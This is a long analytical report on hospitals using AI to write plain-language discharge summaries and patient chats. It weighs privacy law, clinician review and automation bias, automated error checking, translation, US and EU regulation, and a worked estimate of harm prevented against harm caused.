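Cavalier and colleagues also suggest that patients don't show automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. Their survey can't show this, because physicians had checked the AI replies for accuracy and participants had no planted errors to accept or reject. Slightly lower satisfaction could mean that readers became more careful or were just a little disappointed.

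### Records in consumer chatbots

About a third of American adults asked an LLM about their health in the past year, and 41% of those, or about one adult in seven, uploaded personal medical information, according to surveys that Sayres and colleagues cite.

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, covers hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle data for them, but not a company to which patients send their own records. Each such company therefore sets its own rules for collecting, using and sharing the data, according to a privacy lawyer quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). OpenAI's terms of service govern the data it receives, and OpenAI can change those terms at any time, according to a Startup Fortune article quoted in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside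 HIPAA* (2026). A lawyer at the center, which is an advocacy group, called the loss of HIPAA protection "dangerous." Consumer-protection law still gives regulators some power over a company that breaks its published promises, but that is weaker than a rule against sharing the data at all.

OpenAI currently makes fairly strong privacy promises about its health feature, which it opened to American users generally in July 2026 (OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). It doesn't use linked records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its foundation models or target advertising, and it gives them extra encryption, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Users can also withdraw access to their records at any time (Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*, 2026).

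These promises cover records that people link through the health feature. Someone who pastes a discharge summary into an ordinary chat may get only the standard protection, which can depend on a training setting they may never have checked. A summary typically includes a name, date of birth and hospital number. Patients can delete these before pasting, since the chatbot doesn't need them to explain "DAPT x 12 months." It is safer to keep the treatment dates, because Rust's missing dates seem to have led GPT-4o to present old problems as current.

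### What patients would do without it

These risks should be compared with those of having no AI explanation. Many patients misunderstand the original documents, and some get no explanation they can follow. The man with double vision turned to ChatGPT partly because his doctor's explanation hadn't satisfied him. Case reports and lawsuits can't show how often reliance causes harm, because they leave out patients who read a clear warning and went to the hospital in time.

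Some evidence suggests that AI supports conversations with doctors instead of replacing them. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 systematic review, found that people often judged AI answers clearer and more complete than physicians'. The included studies found some inaccuracies but generally no major harmful errors. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, also from 2026, people who said that AI had helped them understand their doctor's reasoning tended to trust their doctors more. This correlation may arise because people who already trust their doctors are more inclined to see the AI as agreeing with them. When the AI and the doctor disagreed, which was uncommon, most people in the study asked for clarification or saw another doctor, and they rarely sided with the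 AI.

Jordan Dale, the chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, wants patients to use ChatGPT Health as long as they show him the chat (Benton, 2026, *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*). He warns that answers go wrong when patients leave out context, and a doctor who reads the chat can see what is missing. The doctor would also see misunderstandings that the patient is unaware of, which a disclaimer cannot reveal.

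Most patients may not mention an AI explanation to a professional unless asked. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, a 2026 survey, 90 of 115 respondents had never discussed AI-generated health information with a professional, although most had at least moderate concerns about its accuracy. Of the 23 who reported a professional's reaction, 14 described it as supportive and 9 as skeptical. The nurse who phones after discharge could ask what the patient has looked up and what answer they got.

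## Clinician review, labelling and legal duties before release

A hospital can catch some errors before the patient goes home by having a clinician compare the plain-language version with the record. This review catches fewer errors than most people would expect, because AI text reads smoothly and the reviewer is usually busy. The law often relies on it anyway. California, for example, requires an AI label on an unreviewed chat but not on a letter that a licensed clinician has reviewed.

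### A procedure for releasing the text

Nobody seems to have tested a complete release procedure for plain-language versions, but the errors researchers have found suggest what one should include. The hospital should generate the text only after the doctor has signed the discharge summary and finalized the medication list. The discharging doctor, or a nurse who knows the patient, should then compare the text with the record. If the ward has a pharmacist, the pharmacist should check the medicines.

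The reviewer should start with the record and look for each important item in the plain-language version. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that draft clinical notes, explains that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognize what isn't there.

Omissions also seem to be the main weakness of AI summaries written for clinicians. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 AI summaries with doctors' summaries of the same stays, without knowing which were which. The AI summaries were less complete but about as correct. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the AI summaries and 95.5% of the doctors'.

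Four kinds of information should come first, because the patient has to act on them and can't work them out alone.

| Check first | Compare with | Example of a dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine changes | The final medication list | The text doesn't mention a stopped drug, so the patient keeps taking it |
| Warning signs | The advice on when to return | The text tells an asthma patient to use the inhaler but not when to seek help |
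| Appointments and tests | The follow-up plan and the booking system | The repeat scan is missing |
| Pending results | The laboratory's list of unfinished tests | The text calls all the tests normal, but one result hasn't arrived |

Pending results are easy to forget because there is nothing to report yet. A patient with a kidney infection may go home on one antibiotic while the laboratory is still testing which drugs kill the bacteria. The plain-language version should include the pending test, who will call her with the result, and what to do if nobody calls.

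The reviewer should approve one exact text, and the software should then lock it so that nobody can regenerate it without a new review.

The patient also needs to know where the text came from and whom to ask about it. A label might read:

> An AI program wrote this explanation from your hospital record on December 4. Nurse Maria Lopez checked your medicines, appointments, warning signs and pending results. If anything here differs from your medicine labels or from what your doctor told you, call Ward 5 on 555-0142. If your doctor changes your treatment later, follow the new instructions.

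This label gives the patient something to compare and a person to call. It also states what the nurse checked, so the patient doesn't assume the nurse verified every sentence. The phone number should reach someone who can open the record, day or night. Since labels reduced satisfaction only slightly in the Duke survey, a hospital has little reason to omit them, even where the law allows.

### What reviewers catch and miss

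The most worrying evidence on clinician review comes from replies to patients' messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians failed to fix two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each faulty draft, and only one dealt with all four.

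The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without editing them, according to Epocrates. Yet 90% of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe. This looks like automation bias, although a simulation with 20 doctors can't show how often it happens on a ward. A doctor who has just treated the patient may also catch more errors than a doctor replying to an invented message.

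If the result applied to discharge documents, review would leave most serious errors in place. For example, if 9 of every 100 plain-language versions contained a serious error, reviewers who missed two-thirds of those errors would release 6 faulty versions.

*For the record* is more encouraging. It reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But misheard words are often easy to notice because they make a sentence absurd, and LLMs rarely make mistakes like that. Doctors in the children's emergency trial described earlier also caught some kinds of error more often than others. They removed most of the unsupported additions but missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations.

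*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) compared edited AI drafts with unedited ones in a small randomized trial at Kyoto University Hospital. Seventeen eye doctors prepared discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients. Some edited AI drafts, and the others wrote from scratch using a template. Specialists who didn't know how each document had been produced scored its quality from 0 to 10.

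| | AI draft, unedited | Doctor alone | AI draft, edited by a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

Editing improved the drafts considerably. The edited drafts scored higher than the doctors' own documents, but in the main analysis this difference was statistically significant only for the referral letters. Only one specialist scored each case, and the hospital's eye department helped develop the software. The documents were written for other clinicians, so the trial doesn't show whether doctors notice sentences that would mislead a patient.

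The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a reviewer can improve a text in many small ways and still miss a serious error. A hospital should therefore judge its reviewers by the serious errors they catch, not by whether the text improves overall.

### How long review takes

Checking a text is often faster than writing it. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, clinicians took 5.1 minutes to review an AI draft about jaw disorders and 18.5 minutes to rewrite a text themselves, and the results were equally accurate. But these were general leaflets, whereas a reviewer of a discharge text also has to compare the draft with the patient's record.

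Editing saves much less time when the text is about a particular patient. In Kyoto, editing a discharge summary took about a minute less than writing one, while editing a referral letter took almost a minute more. Neither difference was statistically significant. Takayama and colleagues suggest that doctors had to rework the fixed template for referral letters because these letters vary more.

Evidence from patient messages is similar. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the AI drafts and nearly always had to edit them. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their workload. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing AI replies may take longer than writing replies from scratch, based on an analysis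 of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors. Memorial Hermann reports that its clinicians save an average of nine seconds per comment on a test result when they start from an AI draft.

Most wards don't write plain-language discharge summaries now, so reviewing AI-generated ones is extra work, even if it takes much less time than writing them by hand. If a hospital discharges 40 patients a day and each review takes five minutes, clinicians will spend 3 hours and 20 minutes a day on reviews. Unless that time is scheduled, reviewers will probably start approving texts after a quick glance.

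### Automated checks

Software can do part of the comparison before a clinician sees the text. The simplest program checks that every drug, dose, number of tablets, date and phone number in the record also appears in the plain version. This would catch the doubled carbamazepine dose in the Australian study, but not the misleading sentence about water pills.

A second AI model can check whether the record supports each statement in the plain version. To find omissions, it also needs a list of items that the plain version must contain. Comparing the overall meaning of the two texts isn't enough, as the missing referrals in Reimann's study showed.

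Hospitals should ask suppliers for the detection rate, which is the share of real errors that their detector finds. There seems to be no published detection rate for plain-language discharge summaries. The detector that checked Epic's chart summaries disagreed with physicians on about 3% of statements, but that figure doesn't show what share of the errors it found. If 3% of statements were wrong, a detector that never flagged anything would also disagree with physicians on 3% of them.

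A hospital can measure the program's detection rate itself by planting errors in old documents that no patient will receive. It might delete 25 warning signs, change 25 doses, remove "not" from 25 sentences and invent 25 appointments. If the program finds 80 of the 100 errors, its detection rate is 80% for errors like these. The hospital should also run the program on correct documents to count false alarms, because a reviewer who sees several per patient will soon ignore all alarms.

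If this program checked the 100 plain versions from the earlier example, it would find about 7 of the 9 serious errors. If the reviewer then corrected those and missed two-thirds of the rest, one or two errors would reach patients instead of six. This assumes that the reviewer reads as carefully as before. Someone who sees "no problems found" may well read less carefully, so the hospital should test the program and its reviewers together.

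### Translated versions

A translation needs its own check because it can add errors to a correct text, and the clinician who approved the English version usually can't read the other language. Plain language isn't always easier to translate. "Furosemide" has a standard equivalent in most languages, but a literal translation of "water pill" may mean nothing to the reader or suggest a pill to take with water.

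Brewster, Tse and colleagues, in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, compared three ways of translating 20 discharge instructions from a children's hospital in Boston into Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, simplified Chinese, Somali and Spanish. GPT-4o translated them alone, professional translators translated them from scratch, or other professional translators edited GPT-4o's version. Forty-two linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the translations without knowing which method had produced them.

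The combined method took an average of 7.1 minutes per text, compared with 16.8 for a professional alone. Raters preferred the combined version 46.5% of the time and the professional's 28.4%. But results varied widely between languages.

| Language | AI draft edited by a professional | Professional alone |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.5 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Somali | 3.9 minutes | 21.0 minutes |
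| Simplified Chinese | 7.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Bengali | 7.5 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| Spanish | 9.0 minutes | 16.5 minutes |
| Armenian | 11.2 minutes | 13.0 minutes |

GPT-4o alone did about as well as professionals in Spanish and Bengali. It did worst in Armenian and Somali, which have less text online for models to learn from. For Armenian, its average quality score was 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for professionals and 3.9 for the combined method. The combined method saved no significant time because the editing took so long.

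GPT-4o's Somali was also poor, yet the professionals spent less than four minutes editing each text. Raters scored the edited versions lower than the professional translations for completeness and fluency, which didn't happen in the same way for the other languages. The editors may have accepted too much of the draft, or they may simply have worked faster. The edited versions still scored well.

The texts averaged 75 words. At the same pace, a 338-word plain version like those at NYU would take about 32 minutes with the combined method and 76 minutes for a professional alone. The reported times exclude waiting for a translation service, which can take days. Current models probably translate better than the 2024 version of GPT-4o, but a hospital still has to test each language separately, because a model that translates well into Spanish may translate poorly into Somali.

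The translator should work from the approved plain-language version. If a clinician later corrects the English text, the translator must update the translation. A program can compare numbers and drug names across the two languages, and a bilingual reviewer should check that negatives and warning signs have kept their meaning.

### What the law requires

The main American and European rules treat a reviewed letter and an unreviewed portal chat differently in some respects but not in others.

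| Rules | Letter that a clinician has reviewed | Portal chat that nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 3030 | No AI disclaimer required | Disclaimer throughout, plus instructions for reaching a person |
| US device rules | Probably not a device if the clinician can check the basis for the text | A device if it gives patients recommendations, though regulators may not enforce the rules |
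| US translation rule | A qualified translator must review a machine translation | No exception for chat, although nobody can review a live answer first |
| EU device law | Depends on the tool's intended purpose | Same test, but a chat that gives advice is more likely to be a device |
| EU AI Act | No duty to put a visible AI label on a private letter | Patients must know that they are talking to AI |

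The California Legislature's *California AB 3030* (2024) requires patient messages that are produced with generative AI and contain clinical information to include a disclaimer and clear instructions for contacting a human. The law has applied since January 1, 2025, and covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices, according to BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare*. ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications* adds that scheduling and billing messages don't count as clinical, and that violations can lead to fines or action against a license.

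According to Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024), the disclaimer must appear at the beginning of an email and stay visible throughout an online chat. Neither requirement applies to a message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed. Health lawyer Carolyn Metnick warns that review could become a rubber stamp and that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security. This concern is realistic because the physicians in Biro's study could have read every draft and still sent most of the errors. Under this law, their patients would have seen no disclaimer.

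Translation complicates the exemption, because if a doctor reviews the English version and a translator reviews the Armenian one, no licensed clinician has read what the patient receives. In that case, the safest course is to keep the disclaimer.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance from January 29, separates software for clinicians from software for patients. FDA doesn't consider a program a device if it gathers care instructions, medication needs and follow-up plans to help a clinician assemble discharge papers. The clinician must be able to check the basis for any recommendations and not rely mainly on the program. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. One of FDA's examples is a program that calculates insulin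 doses for a person with diabetes.

A plain-language version that a clinician reviews is most like the discharge papers, particularly if each statement links to its source in the record. The regulatory status of a portal chat is less clear, because FDA gives no example of a tool that only explains a patient's own record to the patient. The same chat could easily produce an explanation, such as "Furosemide removes extra fluid," and a recommendation, such as "You can skip tomorrow's dose." FDA also still has older policies of not enforcing device requirements for some patient-facing software, so a tool can meet the definition of a device without needing FDA clearance.

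American rules on translation are stricter. The federal regulation *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR) requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when accuracy is essential, when the text is critical to a patient's access to care, or when the language is complex, technical or non-literal. Discharge instructions fall under this requirement. The rule applies to health programs that receive federal health funding, such as hospitals that accept Medicare, according to HHS's *Section 1557*. A court has struck down other parts of the same rules, which concerned gender identity (International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026)).

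A bilingual nurse doesn't automatically qualify as the reviewer. *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, reports that federal officials don't accept an employee's own claim to be proficient. The officials also expect review of critical documents "as soon as practicable." This might allow a hospital to hand over an urgent translation before checking it, but the regulation itself contains no such exception.

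This rule is harder to apply to a chat that answers in Spanish. If the chat translates an English answer, a human should review the translation, which is impossible in a live conversation. If the model writes directly in Spanish, a supplier could argue that this isn't translation. Relying on that argument would be risky for a hospital, because the regulation also requires language assistance to be accurate. A hospital could limit the chat in other languages to sending approved translations and connecting patients with an interpreter.

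In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. A clinician's review doesn't by itself take a tool outside the regulation. Software that only stores or transmits information generally isn't a medical device. A tool that rewrites a summary without adding advice may not be one either, though this is less certain. A chat feature that tells patients whether a new symptom needs treatment is very probably a device. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions usually belongs in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before it goes on the market.

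This classification also matters under the EU's AI Act, which treats an AI system that is itself a medical device as high-risk if it needs such an independent assessment. The maker then has to manage risks, keep logs, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. Under the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, these duties begin on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage. The National Law Review reports both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay doesn't affect device law, which already applies.

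Since August 2026, the AI Act has required chatbot makers to ensure that people know they are interacting with AI, unless it is obvious. This rule applies whether or not the tool is high-risk.

### Counting errors after release

Complaints alone will greatly undercount errors, because patients can report only the ones they notice. Hospitals also need to check a sample of the texts that reviewers have approved.

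*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* offers a practical way to check AI-written text. During a two-month pilot, 31 physicians used AI to draft 7,545 clinic notes and rated 356 of them. They looked for accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations and bias, and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if left uncorrected. A hospital that adapts this method should choose the sample at random and give it to someone who didn't approve the texts, since a reviewer who missed an error may well miss it again.

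The sample has to be fairly large. If checkers find no serious errors in 100 plain versions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At a hospital with 40 discharges a day, that rate would affect more than one patient a day. Portal chats also need sampling, with privacy protections, because clinicians don't normally see them.

The pilot also tracked how much of the AI text physicians changed. If reviewers edit less each month, the model may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading closely. Giving reviewers a few test documents with planted errors would help show which.

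A drop in patients' questions is just as ambiguous. Memorial Hermann reports that patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about test results when clinicians started from an AI draft. The clinicians' messages may have been clearer, but patients also stop asking when they wrongly think they have understood. Clinicians may also have used the drafts mainly for simple results, which would probably prompt fewer questions anyway.

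When someone reports an error, the hospital should record the step at which it arose, such as translation, and whether a reviewer had approved the text. It should also keep the model version and prompt for every text, so that if an update starts dropping the word "not," staff can find everyone who received an affected version. They should phone those patients as well as correct the portal, because some will still be following the printed copy.

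## Weighing better comprehension against added errors

Patients who understand their discharge papers better don't always do better at home. Some would have taken the right pills anyway, and others know about their follow-up scan and still miss it. A tool that adds errors is worth using only if the extra understanding prevents some harm.

No study of AI-written plain-language discharge summaries seems to have measured whether patients returned to the hospital, followed their treatment or made medication errors. The evidence on those outcomes comes from studies of other ways to improve communication at discharge, mainly conversations.

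### Does understanding more keep patients well?

*Interventions to Improve Communication at Hospital Discharge and Rates of Readmission* (Becker, Zumbrunn and colleagues, 2021) pooled 19 randomized trials involving 3,953 patients. Within 30 days, 9.1% of patients who received extra counseling or education were readmitted, compared with 13.5% of those who received usual care, a relative reduction of 31% (95% confidence interval 16% to 44%). Results were fairly consistent across the trials, and the reduction was still 27% in the 11 trials with a low risk of bias.

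The evidence on whether patients follow their prescribed treatment is weaker. Patients in the communication groups were 24% more likely to do so, but the results varied widely, and there were signs that small trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished. In the five most reliable trials, the improvement was only 10%. Becker and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths or emergency visits.

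These results are hard to apply to a rewritten discharge summary because in all 19 trials someone talked to the patient. Usually a pharmacist went through the medicines or a nurse explained the illness. Thirteen of the trials also gave patients something in writing, and readmissions fell by about as much in those (32%) as in the six that didn't (29%). The comparison is rough because the trials differed in other ways too, but it gives no sign that the written material added much.

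Two American trials of inhaler training provide a more direct comparison, and in both, many patients couldn't follow the written instructions they were given. Everyone received spoken and written instructions, and staff also showed half of the patients how to use the inhaler and checked their technique. In the first trial, with 50 patients, 13% of the group with the extra training misused the inhaler a month later, compared with 46% of the others. In the second, with 120 patients, the difference was not significant after one month, but after three months 48% of the group with the extra training misused the inhaler, compared with 76% of the others.

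Other trials in the review show that knowledge, behavior and health don't always improve together:

- In Croatia, a doctor explained each medicine to older patients before they left. Adherence was 89%, compared with 54% under usual care, but six of the 80 counseled patients returned to the hospital and five of the 80 others did.
- In Spain, nurses gave pneumonia patients two half-hour lessons. A month later 98% knew about their diagnosis, compared with 20% of the others, and readmissions were 5% against 17%. There was no significant difference in adherence.
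- In Oman, pharmacists corrected patients' medication lists and explained them at the bedside. The 286 patients who received this help had 27 preventable drug harms, while the 301 others had 59. Readmission rates were almost the same.

These trials were small, so some of the mismatches may be due to chance. The Omani result also suggests that readmission is too crude a measure of a plain-language tool. A patient who takes too much of a blood pressure drug may be dizzy for a week and never go back to the hospital. Trials of AI tools should also count such harms.

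Becker and colleagues left out programs that continued after discharge, and some of those have done even better. *Patient Engagement Interventions to Improve Medication Management of Older Patients* reviews an American trial of nurse-led care before and after discharge, in which 20.3% of patients returned to the hospital within six months, compared with 37.1% under usual care. But this kind of nurse-led care involves far more than giving patients information.

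### Studies of a better page

The largest test of a plain-language discharge document took place in Ontario. *Implementation, spread and impact of the Patient Oriented Discharge Summary (PODS)* (Hahn-Goldberg, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) followed 21 hospitals as they introduced a form that staff fill in for each patient. Patients and families helped design the form, which covers medicines, activity and diet, appointments, symptoms to watch for and where to find help. It has large type and blank space for notes.

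Of 65,221 patients who went home, 64% received the form. Emergency visits and readmissions fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. The hospitals compared results before and after the change, without a control group, and the patients who never got the form may have diluted any effect. Staff also began using teach-back and involving families more often, so even a clear drop in readmissions couldn't have shown that the form alone was responsible.

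Riemenschneider and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 738 heart patients in Dresden. Everyone received the usual discharge letter, and half also got a plain-language letter by post about a week later. Software assembled it, without an LLM, from prewritten passages that matched the hospital's billing codes for diagnoses and procedures. Patients who received the extra letter rated their ability to handle health information at 11.3 out of 16, compared with 10.5 for the others. In the group that received it, 20% had inadequate health literacy, versus 30% in the other group.

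These are patients' own ratings, and the difference is modest. *Associations of an easy-to-understand patient letter on the health literacy of patients* tested an earlier version assembled by hand. That version had no effect on overall health literacy, but scores improved slightly on questions about understanding medical advice and following medication instructions.

*Patient-centered discharge summaries to support safety and individual health literacy* (Schwarz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an Austrian trial in which people revised two discharge summaries, using shorter sentences, larger type and fewer abbreviations. On a scale from 1 (best) to 6, patients rated the revised versions 2.2 for comprehensibility and the originals 3.8. The researchers say their trial can't show whether the revised summaries lead to better care.

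Trials of AI versions haven't tracked patients after discharge either. *Effects of large language model-generated, patient-oriented discharge summaries on patient activation* measured patients' confidence and skills at discharge. The Munich trial with cancer patients will also measure its outcomes on the day of discharge, according to Syfrah. It will at least record how long doctors take to review each text and how often they correct it, which hospitals need to know to calculate what review costs.

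A plain-language version probably prevents some harm, most likely harm from medicines, because readers of the AI letters improved most on that topic and the Omani pharmacists made a difference there too. But there is no good reason to expect a page of text to cut readmissions by anything close to 31%.

### Counting what the model left out

The comprehension gains may also be smaller than they look. In the German study with standardized patients, GPT-4 left out five of the 72 key points that Holderried and colleagues had listed. The main analysis excluded those five, so it measured how well readers understood what the AI letter contained, not how much of the original information reached them.

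To estimate the second figure, count the five dropped points as missed. Readers of the AI letter at least partly stated 75.7% of the other 67 points:

**67 ÷ 72 × 75.7% = 70.4%**

| | Original letter | AI letter, 67 points | AI letter, all 72 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least partly stated | 65.2% | 75.7% | 70.4% |
| Fully stated | 38.5% | 45.7% | 42.5% |

The AI letter's advantage falls from about 10 percentage points to 5. Each case had 24 key points, so a typical reader would learn a little over one extra point from the AI letter instead of two and a half. If the model had left out ten of the 72 points, the advantage would have disappeared.

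The first of this calculation's three assumptions is that all the points matter equally. If the five dropped points were minor, the loss is smaller than it looks, but if one was a warning sign, omitting it could outweigh several gains.

The second is that readers of the original would have understood the five dropped points as often as the rest. If they had missed all five anyway, dropping them would have made no difference, and the AI letter's advantage would still be almost 10 percentage points. If they had understood all five every time, the advantage would be just under 3 percentage points.

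The third is that patients read only the AI letter. Those who also read the original carefully could keep nearly all of the benefit, but few are likely to.

Holderried and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they included all 72 points, which is consistent with the gain of 5 percentage points calculated here. But this smaller figure is more relevant to a hospital that might give patients an unchecked letter. Each point that a reviewer restores adds about one percentage point to the gain.

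Readers in the study seldom gave medically incorrect answers, with no significant difference between the two letters. The AI version helped mainly by making people aware of things they would otherwise have missed.

### A rule for deciding

A hospital can justify using a tool when the harm it prevents is greater than the harm it causes, including the cost of checking it:

**Harm prevented by better understanding > harm from errors that survive review + cost of review**

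The benefit of better comprehension, the harm from added errors and the burden of review all need the same unit, such as patients harmed per 1,000 discharges. Review mostly takes clinicians' time, so the hospital has to estimate how many patients that time would have protected if staff had spent it on something else. The hospital should also count each omission only once, so a dropped warning sign can either reduce the benefit or appear among the errors, but not both.

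Nobody has measured most of these quantities for a real tool. The following numbers are only an illustration, and a hospital should replace them with its own:

- **Harm from misunderstanding.** Of 1,000 patients, 100 come to some harm after discharge because they missed or misunderstood something. The control group in Oman had about 20 preventable drug harms per 100 patients, though many of those probably had other causes.
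- **Benefit of the plain version.** It prevents 15 of these 100 harms. Readers in the German study missed 30% fewer of the points the AI letter contained, and the harm falls by only half as much because people don't always act on what they know.
- **Errors.** Of 1,000 AI letters, 90 contain a serious error. Doctors flagged a possible safety risk in 18 of 100 reviews in the study by Zaretsky and colleagues, which used a 2023 model, so half that rate seems reasonable for a newer one.
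- **Review.** The reviewer misses two-thirds of the serious errors, as the doctors in the simulation with patient messages did.
- **Consequences.** One in ten surviving errors harms someone. In the other cases the patient or a pharmacist notices, or nothing comes of it.
- **Cost.** Each review takes five minutes, or 83 hours for 1,000 letters. Spent on other care, this time would protect two patients.

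The table applies the rule to three kinds of AI tool and two human alternatives. The last column doubles the harm caused, because the errors may be more frequent or more serious than assumed.

| Per 1,000 patients | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Cost of staff time | Net benefit | Net benefit if harm caused doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI letter, reviewed, given with the original | 15 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
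| Same, with an error-checking program first | 15 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 11 |
| AI letter, unreviewed | 15 | 9 | 0 | 6 | −3 |
| Chat, questions about the record | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Chat, questions about new symptoms | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Plain letter written by a doctor | 15 | 3 | 12 | 0 | −3 |
| Teach-back by a nurse | 18 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 14 |

### Letters with and without review

With these numbers, the reviewed letter passes, but the unreviewed one does almost as well. A reviewer who misses two-thirds of the errors prevents only three harms per 1,000 letters, and the time spent on review offsets two of them. Review looks more valuable in the last column, where it turns a net harm into a small benefit.

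The unreviewed letter would fail if more than one in six of its serious errors hurt someone. Nobody knows the real share, so releasing such letters would be risky. In the study by Rust and colleagues, doctors rated the harmlessness of GPT-4o's versions by judging the text, without seeing what happened to patients.

If reviewers stay alert, a program that finds about 80% of the errors before the reviewers read the letter improves the result more than their review does.

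We can hope that only one in ten surviving errors does harm, partly because patients also receive the original. The patient may never open it, but a relative, a pharmacist or the next doctor might. If the plain letter replaced the original, it would be safer to use the last column.

The result depends even more on what patients receive now. Suppose the hospital already gives them clear instructions, so the AI letter prevents only 5 harms instead of 15. Both the reviewed letter (5 − 6 − 2 = −3) and the unreviewed one (5 − 9 = −4) then do more harm than good. Only the version with the error-checking program still passes, and barely. A hospital that gives patients only a clinical summary can therefore accept a less accurate tool than a hospital that already gives them clear instructions.

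### An open-ended chat

There seems to be no good data on hospital chats, so the figures in the chat's two rows are guesses. For the first row, suppose that half of the 1,000 patients each ask four questions about their record. If 1% of the 2,000 answers contain a serious error and one in ten of those errors harms someone, the chat harms two patients. The ten harms it prevents partly overlap with those that the letter prevents, so offering both would prevent fewer harms than the sum of the two figures.

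When patients ask about new symptoms, however, a chatbot may not help overall. In the British experiment with invented illnesses, people with a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people without one. This result would be expected if the good and bad answers canceled out, so the table puts both at ten. Newer models may well do better, but a hospital should want evidence of that before it offers such advice under its own name. Until then, it could limit the chat to explaining the record and pass questions about symptoms to a nurse.

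Unlike teach-back, an AI chat is available at any hour. Its main weakness is that it usually responds only to what the patient asks. A patient who wrongly believes that he should take his blood thinner only when he feels unwell has no reason to ask about it, but a nurse using teach-back will ask him to explain his medicines and find the mistake.

### Compared with what people can do

A doctor could write the plain letter instead. The table assumes that doctors' letters help patients as much as the AI's and contain a third as many serious errors, which may be too favorable to busy doctors. Each letter took half an hour in the German study with older readers, so 1,000 letters would take 500 hours. At the same rate as before, spending those hours on letters would mean that twelve patients miss the protection they could have had from other care. Riemenschneider and colleagues suspect that the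 extra work explains why such letters have rarely spread beyond research, even though patients like them.

The software in Dresden offers a compromise. Clinicians can check each prewritten passage once instead of every letter, and the software can't invent a symptom. It can still use the wrong passage if the billing code is wrong. It can also probably explain a common diagnosis better than why a particular patient's dose changed.

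Teach-back has the best result in the table. In Delft, the share of patients with incomplete understanding a few days later was about 36% lower with teach-back. The table's figures are again based on the assumption that harm falls by half as much. They include five minutes per patient because ward patients have more to go over than most emergency patients.

The estimate is probably too favorable, since the Delft patients usually received nothing in writing. But it shows that the value of review depends on what the reviewer would otherwise be doing. If a nurse has five minutes per patient and can either check an AI letter or do teach-back, the letter prevents a net nine harms and teach-back a net 17. Even if teach-back prevented only half as much harm as the table assumes, the two would be nearly equal. A ward that gave up teach-back to make time for reviewing AI letters would probably leave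 its patients worse off.

On many wards, staff hardly ever use teach-back, so the realistic alternative to the AI letter is the clinical summary with little explanation. Teach-back and the letter also make up for each other's weaknesses. Patients forget much of what they learn through teach-back within days, but they can reread a letter at home, and teach-back lets a nurse check whether they have understood it. A nurse who has just checked the medicines and warning signs in the letter could begin by asking about those.
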